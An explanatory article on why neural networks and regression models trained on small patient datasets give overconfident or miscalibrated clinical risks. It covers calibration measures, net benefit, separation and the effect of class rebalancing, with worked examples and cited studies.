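# Overfitting and overconfidence in neural clinical risk models trained on small patient datasets

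## What does it mean for a clinical risk model to be overconfident?

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, readmission or a tumour proving malignant. Statisticians traditionally built these models with regression, but researchers now also train neural networks, often on the records of only a few hundred or a few thousand patients. A risk model is overconfident when its probabilities are too extreme, meaning too close to 100% for high-risk patients and too close to 0% for low-risk patients. An overconfident model may still rank patients correctly by risk, which is one reason the fault goes unnoticed. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite systematic reviews showing that studies check how well models rank patients far more often than they check whether the probabilities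 are accurate.

### From a table of patients to a probability

Clinical risk models are often trained on electronic health record (EHR) data, meaning the diagnoses, laboratory values and drugs that staff record in routine care. Modellers arrange these data in a table with one row per patient or hospital stay, one column for each predictor (such as age, kidney function or whether the patient takes a blood thinner) and a last column for the outcome, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Real tables have missing values. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1,122 patients who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven between 1999 and 2015. Its preferred model has six predictors: age, the largest diameter of the tumour, the share of the tumour that is solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, and two yes-or-no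 findings about the tumour. CA125 was missing for 31% of the patients, so the researchers estimated it from the other five predictors.

Logistic regression gets from a row of such a table to a risk in two steps. It first adds up the evidence:

η = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the patient's values, while the constant α and the weights β come from the data. The total η can be any number, so it cannot itself be a probability. It is the log-odds, or logit: the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Undoing the logarithm gives

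p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

A logit of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, 0 to 50%, 2.2 to 90%, and 4.6 to 99%.

A small feed-forward neural network converts the logit to a probability in the same way as logistic regression, but it computes the logit using a layer of hidden units. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the patient's values and applies a simple function to it, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The logit is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. With that common function, each unit contributes only when its sum is positive, so the units together can produce bends and interactions (such as age mattering more when kidney function is poor) that logistic regression includes only if the modeller adds them.

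The drawback of a neural network is the number of weights to estimate. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compared models that used the same five predictors. Logistic regression had 6 parameters to estimate, a network with one hidden layer of 40 units had 281, and a network with two hidden layers of 180 units had 33,841. Some of the training samples had 500 patients.

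### Overfitting, and what counts as small

Training sets a model's weights so that its predictions fit the outcomes in the development sample, the patients used to build the model. The weights capture some real patterns and some chance ones. If five of the six patients on a rarely prescribed drug happened to die, a flexible enough model will give the drug a large weight. Overfitting means learning such chance patterns, which do not hold in new patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) attribute it to a modelling strategy that is too complex for the amount of data, and they give neural networks as one example.

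Plain regression can overfit too, even when the model has the correct form. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on four predictors with true weights of 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77, and fitted the correct logistic regression to 100 simulated patients. The estimated weights were −0.12, 0.74, 0.23 and 0.59, so the first had the wrong sign and the second was twice its true size. With 10,000 patients, the estimates were 0.17, 0.38, 0.59 and 0.77.

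Whether a dataset is small depends more on its number of events than on its number of patients. An event is a patient with the outcome, and the event rate is the share of patients who have it. If the outcome is death and the event rate is 3%, a dataset of 1,000 patients has only 30 events. A model trained on it has only those 30 deaths from which to learn how patients who die differ from those who survive, and the 970 survivors can't make up for the shortage. With ten candidate parameters, the dataset has 3 events per variable (events divided by candidate parameters). For the network with 281 weights, the figure is about 0.1. When more than half of patients have the outcome, the relevant count is the number of patients without it, because they are the smaller group.

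### A perfect ranking with four wrong risks

Imagine 480 patients with suspected pneumonia, of whom 240 turn out to have it. A risk model sorts them into four equal groups.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With pneumonia | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| 90% | 120 | 90 | 75% |

The model ranks the groups perfectly, since a higher predicted risk always goes with a higher actual rate. All four risks are wrong.

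Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and complete separation gives 1. In the pneumonia cohort the AUC is 0.73. No other ordering of the four groups would raise it, because some patients in the low-risk groups have pneumonia and some in the high-risk groups do not. Replacing the four predicted risks with the correct ones would leave the AUC at 0.73, because it depends only on the order of the risks.

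Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but the probabilities would then be too low to support advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

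The property that the pneumonia model lacks is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the event rate. For the pneumonia model, both are 50%. They differed when researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women from a later period than its development data. Its predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.23. The risks were too low on average, even though the AUC was 0.91.

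The calibration intercept measures the same error on the logit scale. It is the constant that must be added to every predicted logit to make the average predicted risk equal the event rate. The target is 0. A positive value means the predicted risks are too low on average, and a negative value means they are too high. For ADNEX the intercept was 0.81, and a shift of that size would turn a predicted 10% into about 20%.

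Overconfidence shows up in the calibration slope. To find it, researchers take patients with known outcomes and fit a logistic regression with the predicted logit as its only input:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The slope is b, the factor by which predicted log-odds must be multiplied to match observed outcomes. A slope of 1 means the spread of the predicted risks is about right. If the slope is below 1, the risks are too extreme and the model is overconfident. If it is above 1, they are too close to the event rate. The constant a in this equation is not quite the calibration intercept, which comes from the same equation with b fixed at 1.

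In the pneumonia cohort, a is exactly 0 and b is exactly 0.5, so the logit of the actual risk is half the logit of the predicted risk. A predicted risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, or a logit of 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, which is odds of 3 to 1, so the actual risk is 75%. A predicted risk of 99% is odds of 99 to 1. Halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, giving about 10 to 1, or an actual risk of 91%. This error is 8 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first prediction, but the chance of escaping the outcome is about 1 in 11 instead of the predicted 1 in 100. Similarly, when the predicted risk is 1%, the actual risk is 9%.

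In this example, a predicted risk of 50% is correct, and the errors grow as predictions move away from 50% in either direction. Most outcomes in medicine are rarer than that, so the point where the errors change sign is usually lower. If the slope is 0.5 and the errors change sign at 10%, a predicted 30% is really 18%, and a predicted 2% is really 4.5%. A model for a rare outcome can therefore be overconfident without predicting risks anywhere near 99%.

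The logistic regression that Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues built on 100 patients had a calibration slope of 0.80 in 10,000 new patients, while the one they built on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00. The number of events matters as much as the number of patients. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and fitted, among other models, a form of logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few. With 200 patients, its median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75 when the event rate was 10% (about 20 events), and fell to 0.53 in the simplest scenario when the rate was 3% (about 6 events).

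A calibration curve gives more detail than the slope, which is one number for the whole range of risks. The curve plots the actual rate against the predicted risk, either for groups of patients (often tenths of the sample) or as a smoothed line. A well calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The pneumonia model's curve would start above the diagonal and end below it, which is typical of overconfidence.

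Two common measures summarize the calibration curve as an average distance from the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups patients by predicted risk and averages the absolute gaps between each group's average predicted risk and its actual rate, weighted by group size. For the pneumonia cohort, the gaps are 15, 13, 13 and 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.14. The integrated calibration index (ICI) averages the absolute gap between each patient's predicted risk and a smoothed curve of the actual risk, without grouping patients. The ECE depends on the group boundaries, the ICI depends on the smoother, and both are noisy in small test sets.

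Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, a study of hospitalised patients with schizophrenia, reports similar ECEs for two models on the same test set, 0.099 for a logistic regression and 0.118 for a two-stage model. However, the logistic regression had a calibration slope of 0.65, which indicates overconfidence, while the two-stage model was strongly underconfident, with a slope of 2.69.

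The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. The pneumonia model scores 0.225. The correct four risks would score 0.205, and giving everyone the event rate of 50% would score 0.25. In general, giving everyone the event rate π scores π(1 − π). At an event rate of 3% this is 0.029, so a Brier score of 0.03 can look very good even when the model has no predictive value.

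### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged these measures in a hierarchy of strictness, in which a model that meets one level also meets every level above it in the table.

| Level | What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk equals the event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept |
| Weak | Calibration intercept is 0 and slope is 1 | Logistic regression on the predicted logit |
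| Moderate | Among patients with predicted risk r, a share r have the outcome | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of predictor values | Hardly ever possible |

The pneumonia model is calibrated at the mean level but not at the weak level. A weakly calibrated model can still be wrong across much of its range. In one simulation that Van Calster and colleagues ran for the hierarchy, the true risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the fitted model used the raw value. On its development data, the model had a calibration intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, because standard fitting of a logistic regression forces those values there, but its calibration curve still bent away from the diagonal.

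Most people use "calibration" to mean moderate calibration, where about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A moderately calibrated model can still misstate individual risks. If half of those 100 patients are old and have a true risk of 30%, and the other half are young and have a true risk of 10%, the 20% prediction matches the group's average but is off by 10 percentage points for every patient. Moderate calibration also doesn't make a model informative, since a model that gave all 480 pneumonia patients a risk of 50% would satisfy it if half of them had the outcome.

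Strong calibration would remove the first problem, but it is unrealistic. Four predictors with three values each give 81 combinations, and in a test set of 100 patients many combinations had only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. Even a model developed on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000 was visibly off for individual combinations. Near-perfect results required 10 million patients for development and 10 million for testing, in a simulation where the researchers already knew the correct form of the model. They call strong calibration a utopia and warn that pursuing it leads to overly complex models that overfit, which makes moderate calibration the sensible target.

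### When a wrong risk changes the treatment

A wrong probability does harm only when someone acts on it. Doctors often act on a threshold t, treating patients whose risk is t or more. The threshold should reflect how bad it is to miss a patient who needs treatment compared with treating one who doesn't. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were 20% or more. At 20% there are four men without cancer for each man with it, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t), are the weight given to an unnecessary intervention relative to a necessary one.

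Net benefit uses this weight to score a model's decisions:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number treated who have the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number treated who do not. Treating nobody scores 0. A model is worth using only if it scores higher than both treating nobody and treating everybody. A model that scores lower than either is harmful in the sense that doctors would make better decisions without it.

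Suppose doctors give antibiotics to patients whose predicted risk of pneumonia is 20% or more. The lowest-risk group has a predicted risk of 10%, so its patients are not treated. But 25% of them have pneumonia, which leaves 30 people with pneumonia untreated. Using the model gives 210 true positives and 150 false positives, for a net benefit of 210/480 − (150/480) × 0.25 = 0.359. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 0.375. The model therefore does worse than treating everyone, even though it ranks the groups perfectly and its average predicted risk is exactly right.

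The 2024 overview by Van Calster and colleagues includes a larger version of this experiment, averaged over 2,000 simulated datasets with an event rate of 30%. Doubling the true log-odds left the AUC at 0.746 but lowered the calibration slope to 0.50. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit fell from 0.231 to 0.204, which is below the value of about 0.227 for treating everyone. But the share of patients the model classified correctly at that threshold rose from 41% to 63%. A researcher who picked models by accuracy would have chosen the overconfident one, because accuracy weights missed cases and needless treatments equally.

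Errors in the average predicted risk can be just as harmful. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues describes a test of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

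Miscalibration is not always so harmful. ADNEX underestimated risk on average, but at a threshold of 10% it still had a net benefit of 0.443, compared with about 0.428 for treating every tumour as malignant. It gave only 20 of the 434 malignant tumours a risk below 10%.

Moderate calibration rules out this kind of harm. If patients with predicted risk r really have an event rate of r, the average net benefit of treating one of them is r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (r − t)/(1 − t). This is positive when r is above the threshold t and negative when r is below it, so treating exactly the patients at or above t cannot do worse than treating everybody or nobody. Weak calibration does not guarantee this.

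### Three confidence gaps

A model can convey more certainty than its data support by predicting risks that are too extreme or risks that are wrong on average. These are separate errors, and a model can make both. A logistic regression for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predicted risks were too high on average (intercept below 0) and too spread out (slope below 1). Overfitting shows mainly in the slope, while risks that are wrong on average are more typical of a model applied to a different population.

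A third gap can remain for individual patients even when the intercept, slope and curve are all satisfactory. This gap is harder to define because a patient has no single true risk to compare the prediction with. Barreñada and colleagues explain that a predicted risk is the event rate among people with the same predictor values. Adding or dropping a predictor puts the patient in a different group with a different rate.

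Some of the uncertainty in a predicted risk is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the randomness of the event. Two patients who match on every predictor in the best possible model can still have different outcomes, and a patient's death does not prove that a predicted risk of 10% was wrong. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing what the best possible model is. A predicted probability expresses only the aleatoric uncertainty. A model trained on a million records and a model trained on a hundred can both predict a 50% risk, though the second might easily have predicted 30% or 70% if it had been trained on another hundred patients.

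Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's predicted risk depends on the training sample. They fitted the same model to 100 random samples of 400 patients each and applied every version to the same 100 new patients. The middle 95% of the predictions for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average, as from 10% to 32%. With a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 6% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient. With 10,000 patients per sample, the span shrank to 4 percentage points, yet the usual measures of discrimination and calibration differed little between the small and large samples. Miller and Blume found that retraining a neural network on the same data with a different random seed could shift a patient's predicted risk about as much as replacing the whole training set.

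## Why do neural networks trained on few patients give wrong risks?

Training on a small sample leaves random errors in a network's weights, which spread the predicted risks too widely. A network that can classify every training patient correctly can also push those risks close to 0% and 100%. Both problems are more likely when the data are tables of health records. Many researchers introduce another error by rebalancing their training data so that patients with and without the outcome are equally common, which moves the average predicted risk far from the event rate.

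### Noise in the weights spreads the risks

Because a model's weights contain random errors, the logit it computes for a patient is the true logit plus an error. The errors make the computed logits vary more between patients than the true logits do. If the errors are unrelated to the true logits, the two variances add up, and the calibration slope is roughly the share of the total that is real:

slope ≈ V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

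When the errors vary as much as the true logits, the slope is 0.5. Patients with the highest predicted risks are there partly because their true risk is high and partly because errors raised their predictions, but only their true risk affects their outcomes. Their predictions therefore tend to be too high, and predictions for patients at the bottom tend to be too low. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015) describes this overconfidence in overfitted models.

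Nobody can observe the errors directly, but for standard regression there is a quick estimate of the slope that needs only the development data. It is the heuristic shrinkage factor:

s = (χ² − p) / χ²

Here p is the number of parameters, excluding the constant. The model chi-square, χ², measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model that predicts the overall event rate for every patient, and equals twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. Even a useless predictor adds 1 to χ² on average, by chance, so about p of the χ² is noise.

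Suppose a model with 20 parameters has a χ² of 40. Twenty useless predictors would produce a χ² of about 20 by chance, so the expected slope is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5. If only five of the predictors were informative, a model with just those five would have a χ² of about 25 and an expected slope of 0.8. Keeping all 20 parameters but doubling the number of patients would also raise the slope, to 0.67, because the part of χ² due to real effects would double to 40 while the part due to noise would stay at 20.

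*Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that under standard conditions the expected shrinkage is close to the calibration slope in new patients. The shrinkage formula does not apply to neural networks, although the underlying mechanism is the same. For a network with 281 weights and a χ² of 40, it gives a meaningless value of −6. Many of a network's weights are partly redundant, and training usually stops before all of them are fully fitted, so the effective number of parameters is lower than 281 and hard to determine.

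### When the model classifies every training patient correctly

Noise alone gives a slope below 1. A flexible network can go much further, because of the way it trains.

Logistic regression and neural networks are normally trained by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Each patient contributes −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A patient who died contributes 0.31 if the predicted risk of death was 73%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

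Statisticians call it separation when a network gives a positive logit to every training patient who died and a negative logit to every one who survived. Multiplying the weights and constant of the output layer by 5 then lowers every patient's loss, because every logit already has the correct sign. For a patient who died, a logit of 1 becomes 5, the predicted risk rises from 73% to 99.3%, and the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.007. For a survivor with a logit of −1, the predicted risk falls from 27% to 0.7%, and the loss drops by the same amount. This scaling does not change the AUC. Larger multipliers lower the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it, and the predicted risks get closer to 0 and 1 the longer training continues.

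One misclassified patient is enough to stop this. Imagine ten training patients, nine with a logit of size 1 on the correct side and one with a logit of size 1 on the wrong side. If the logits are multiplied by c, the total loss is

9 log(1 + e^(−c)) + log(1 + e^c)

The loss is lowest when c = log 9, or about 2.2. The model then gives each patient a 90% probability of the outcome it predicts, which matches its actual success rate of nine out of ten. Raising c further would increase the loss on the misclassified patient by more than it reduced the loss on the other nine. A more flexible model that also classifies the tenth patient correctly can keep lowering its loss by raising c, which pushes its probabilities toward 0% and 100%.

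Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, use earlier theory to make the argument about growing weights. They note that researchers commonly keep training networks after the networks classify every training case correctly. From then on, the loss on new data can rise while the error rate keeps falling. A modeller who tracks accuracy would see steady improvement while the predicted probabilities got worse. Early stopping and weight decay, which penalises large weights, limit how much the weights grow.

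Separation is easy when a model has at least as many weights as patients. For a linear model with 100 patients and 100 weights, choosing a logit for every patient means solving 100 equations with 100 unknowns. Unless one patient's values are an exact linear combination of other patients' values, there is a solution for any choice of logits, such as 5 for everyone who died and −5 for everyone who survived. There would still be a solution if the outcomes were shuffled among the patients. If the outcomes are coin flips, a linear model with only 50 weights still has a 50% chance of separating 100 patients. The larger of Miller and Blume's networks had about 68 weights per patient when they trained it on 500 patients.

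In medicine, the predictors almost never fully determine the outcome, so a model that fits its training data perfectly will give wrong risks. If 100 patients each have a 20% risk of dying and 20 of them die, the best possible model gives them all 20% and has an average loss of 0.50. To reach a loss near zero, a model has to give close to 100% to the 20 who died and close to 0% to the other 80, based on chance differences in their records. Future patients of the same kind will also have a 20% risk, but the model will give each of them one of these two extreme predictions, depending on which training patients they happen to resemble. If it gives 99% to a fifth of them and 1% to the rest, its average loss in these new patients is about 1.5, three times that of the best model.

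Byrd and Lipton created a situation like this by deliberately mislabelling 5% of their training images. No rule could then correctly predict the label of every new image labelled in the same way, but a network could still separate the training images by label.

Regression models can come close to separation too. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on up to ten predictors and fitted standard logistic regression to samples sized with a widely used formula. When the predictors were strong (an AUC around 0.90), extreme fitted risks were common, even though the software showed normal convergence.

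### Are larger networks more overconfident?

Researchers first paid wide attention to this problem in image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a 1998 design and a 110-layer network with a more recent design on the same images. The newer network was more accurate but clearly overconfident, while the older one's average confidence was close to its accuracy. Calibration also got worse when the researchers made networks deeper or wider, or reduced the weight decay. They traced this to the pattern described above, in which the held-out loss rises late in training while the error rate still falls. They also showed that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, corrected much of the miscalibration.

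Later work did not support the general rule that many people took from this, that more powerful networks are less well calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some of the newest image classifiers were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, so they concluded that architecture matters a great deal.

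There is less evidence from clinical tables, but it also suggests that overconfidence is not built into neural networks. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of clinical models on ten datasets. A feed-forward network that predicted self-reported diabetes from 35 features in a survey of 253,680 American adults had a calibration slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.09. With that many people and so few features, it had little chance of separating the data. They also tested TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is pretrained on many other tables and reads a new dataset as input. On a dataset of only 1,768 ketone measurements, its slope was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for logistic regression. Neither network was trained from scratch on a few hundred patients, which is the case where the separation argument applies most strongly.

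An experiment with decision trees helps to explain why a model's size alone is a poor guide to its calibration. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) added trees to a random forest and boosting rounds to a boosted model, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on five public datasets. The random forest's ECE improved from 0.062 with 5 trees to 0.024 with 300, while the boosted model's worsened from 0.061 after 10 rounds to 0.125 after 500. A random forest averages its trees, so additional trees cancel out noise. Boosting uses each new tree to correct the errors the model still makes on the training data, so once it has learned the real patterns, it starts fitting chance ones.

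### What health record tables add

Electronic health record tables contain many diagnosis and drug codes, most of which are rare in any one sample. If only three patients have a code that is unrelated to the outcome, and the event rate is 10%, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three has the outcome. Logistic regression without regularisation can then always reduce its loss by making the code's weight more negative, so the next patient with that code gets a predicted risk near 0%. This is separation within a group of three patients, and in a table with 100 such codes it would happen with about 73 of them.

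With enough predictors, fitting noise can ruin a model's ranking of patients as well as its probabilities. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) simulated suicide attempts at a rate of about 0.9%, using the records of about 3 million mental health patients with 149 predictors, nearly all yes-or-no. Logistic regression trained on a million patients had an AUC of 0.855. Trained on 5,000 patients, with about 46 attempts, it had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the AUC to 0.81 with training samples of the same size. The small samples therefore contained useful information that the unpenalised model missed because it fitted noise.

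A neural network has more weights to estimate from the same table. With 149 predictors and a single layer of 40 hidden units, it has 6,041. Image networks limit the number of weights by reusing the same ones across the image. Byrd and Lipton's network, for example, applied filters of three by three pixels across the whole picture. An edge looks much the same in one corner as in another, so a filter can learn from every position in every image. In a table, the order of the columns is arbitrary. What a network learns about potassium does not help it interpret age, and each extra column adds 40 weights to learn from the same few events.

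Whether a test result is missing can itself carry information about risk, and using that information can make overfitting worse. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so having a result at all suggests a higher risk. Modellers often add a column to mark whether each test is missing. This can double the number of predictors, and a network may then learn the ordering habits of one hospital's staff.

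Values that look like errors can carry information. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients in Boston, and removed 1,890 patients as suspected errors because their recorded age was over 300 years. MIMIC-III disguises the ages of patients over 89 this way to protect their privacy, so the removed patients were the oldest in the database.

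Tables also mix yes-or-no findings with laboratory values on very different scales. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a Vietnamese study, reports a median level of 170 for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but a quarter of the patients who died had levels above 10,389. In a network whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero, the logit eventually follows a straight line as a value increases. An unusually high result can therefore give a patient a risk near 0% or 100% in a range with hardly any training data, unless the modeller caps such values or takes their logarithm.

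Finally, the number of rows can be much larger than the number of people. One of the datasets that Andersen and colleagues used has 27,829 weeks of glucose readings from 205 people with type 1 diabetes. Rows from the same person resemble each other, so these rows contain far less information than rows from 27,829 different people would. A flexible model can also learn to identify a person from a combination of age, sex and chronic conditions and then predict whatever happened to that person before.

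Carriero and colleagues avoided this by keeping only each patient's latest stay in intensive care. But patients who die have no later stays, so deaths are more common among latest stays than among all stays. A model trained on latest stays to predict death will therefore tend to overestimate the risk for a newly admitted patient.

### Rebalancing the classes

Unlike the errors so far, the next one comes from a step that many modellers take deliberately when an outcome is rare.

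If 5% of patients have the outcome, a model that declares everyone to be low-risk is 95% accurate. A perfectly calibrated model may do just that if the modeller counts only predictions above 50% as high-risk, since few patients have a risk that high. Machine learning researchers call this the class imbalance problem, and they often respond by changing the training data until half of the patients have the outcome. There are several ways to do it:

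- Random undersampling discards patients without the outcome.
- Random oversampling duplicates patients with the outcome.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents new patients with the outcome. It picks a real one, finds another among that patient's nearest neighbours with the outcome, and places the new patient at a random point on the line between them.
- Class weights leave the data alone but make each patient with the outcome count for more in the loss.

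*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced SMOTE, and that half of those works are from outside computer science.

The effect on the predicted risks follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the event rate, and let L(x) be how many times more common the predictor values x are among patients with the outcome than among those without it. The true odds for a patient with those values are

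odds(x) = π/(1 − π) × L(x)

Random undersampling and oversampling change how many patients are in each group but not what the patients in each group are like, so L(x) stays the same. If the new event rate is π*, a model trained on the rebalanced data will learn the odds π*/(1 − π*) × L(x). On the logit scale, the difference is a constant:

learned logit = true logit + log(π*/(1 − π*)) − log(π/(1 − π))

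When a modeller rebalances the training data so that the share of patients with the outcome rises from 5% to 50%, the second term is zero and the third adds log 19, or 2.94, so all the predicted odds are 19 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 1, so the model predicts 50%. A predicted risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and dividing by 19 gives 0.21, a true risk of about 17%.

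| True risk | Predicted risk after rebalancing from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 17% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% |

Doctors who treated everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat everyone with a true risk above 0.6%. This error would not affect the AUC, because the ranking of patients stays the same. Weighting each patient with the outcome 19 times as heavily has the same effect as including 19 copies of that patient in the training data.

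### How large the error is in practice

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested rebalancing in 24 simulated scenarios. They varied the event rate (1%, 10% or 30%), the number of predictors (from 3 to 24) and the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000 patients). In each scenario they repeated the whole process 2,000 times, fitting logistic regression with and without a penalty to the original data and to data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Then they tested the models on 100,000 new patients with the original event rate.

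The median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03 without rebalancing, and close to the values given by the formula with it. The intercepts were also close to the formula's values in a case study of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, and in the diabetes network that Andersen and colleagues retrained. In a sepsis dataset from the same collection, where the outcome was survival and 92.6% of patients survived, rebalancing made the predicted chance of survival too low by almost exactly the amount the formula gives.

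| Data | Event rate | Intercept predicted by the formula | Intercept measured after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated patients | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulated patients | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Diabetes survey (neural network) | 14% | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |
| Survival in sepsis | 93% | +2.53 | +2.53 to +2.54 |

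Rebalancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients, as the median AUC in the simulations was never higher with rebalancing than without it. In the ovarian study, the rebalanced models detected more of the cancers, but lowering the cut-off of the model trained on the original data had much the same effect. At a cut-off of 50%, that model detected 31% of the malignant tumours. With the cut-off at the event rate of 19%, its results were about the same as those of the rebalanced models, which detected between 69% and 75%. The rebalanced models also had a negative net benefit at treatment thresholds of 30% or more, meaning that using them would be worse than referring nobody.

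Rebalancing can also make a model more overconfident. In the simulations, SMOTE lowered the calibration slope, and oversampling lowered it less. A likely reason is that SMOTE invents patients by interpolating between near neighbours, so the invented patients vary less than real ones on each predictor, though the loss is smaller than the one-third that random pairs would produce. The patients with the outcome then look more alike than they are, so the two groups seem easier to tell apart and the model's weights grow.

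Undersampling throws data away. In a dataset of 2,500 patients with an event rate of 1%, it left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without. With 24 predictors, standard logistic regression could separate these two groups, so it failed to converge.

Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to more flexible models, though not to neural networks. They compared 30 combinations of algorithm and rebalancing method in 18 scenarios, again with 2,000 simulated datasets in each. In a scenario with 247 patients, eight predictors and an event rate of 20%, SMOTE lowered the median slope from 0.85 to 0.71 for logistic regression and from 0.79 to 0.41 for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. Correcting the intercept would not change these slopes. The researchers also developed all 30 models on 976 of the Boston intensive care patients, 166 of whom had died within 90 days, and tested them on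 33,122 others. Every model that used rebalancing overestimated the risk.

One example is the heart failure study by Hoang and colleagues, which followed 572 patients admitted to a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, 53 of whom died there. The study had 31 candidate predictors, or 1.7 events per variable. The researchers trained six models, none of them a neural network, and used both SMOTE and class weights. The training set contained 40 deaths and 389 survivors, so balancing it with SMOTE would require about 350 synthetic deaths, all interpolated from the same 40 patients.

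On the 143 test patients, the calibration intercepts ranged from −1.00 to −1.91. At an intercept of −1.91, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 13%. All six models had a worse Brier score than predicting the event rate for every patient would have. An older American score based on seven routine items had an intercept of −0.10 and the best Brier score. The random forest had a slightly higher AUC than this score (0.846 against 0.817), but the test set included only 13 deaths, too few to tell which ranked patients better. Reducing the rebalancing or leaving it out improved calibration and hardly changed how the models ranked patients.

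### Class weights in a network that separates its data

The formula for the offset assumes that a model cannot fit its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton studied networks that can, training them to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after enough passes through the data this effect had largely disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights ended up classifying images the same way about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern. In both studies, a penalty on large network parameters brought some of the effect back, while dropout (randomly switching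 off hidden units during training) did not.

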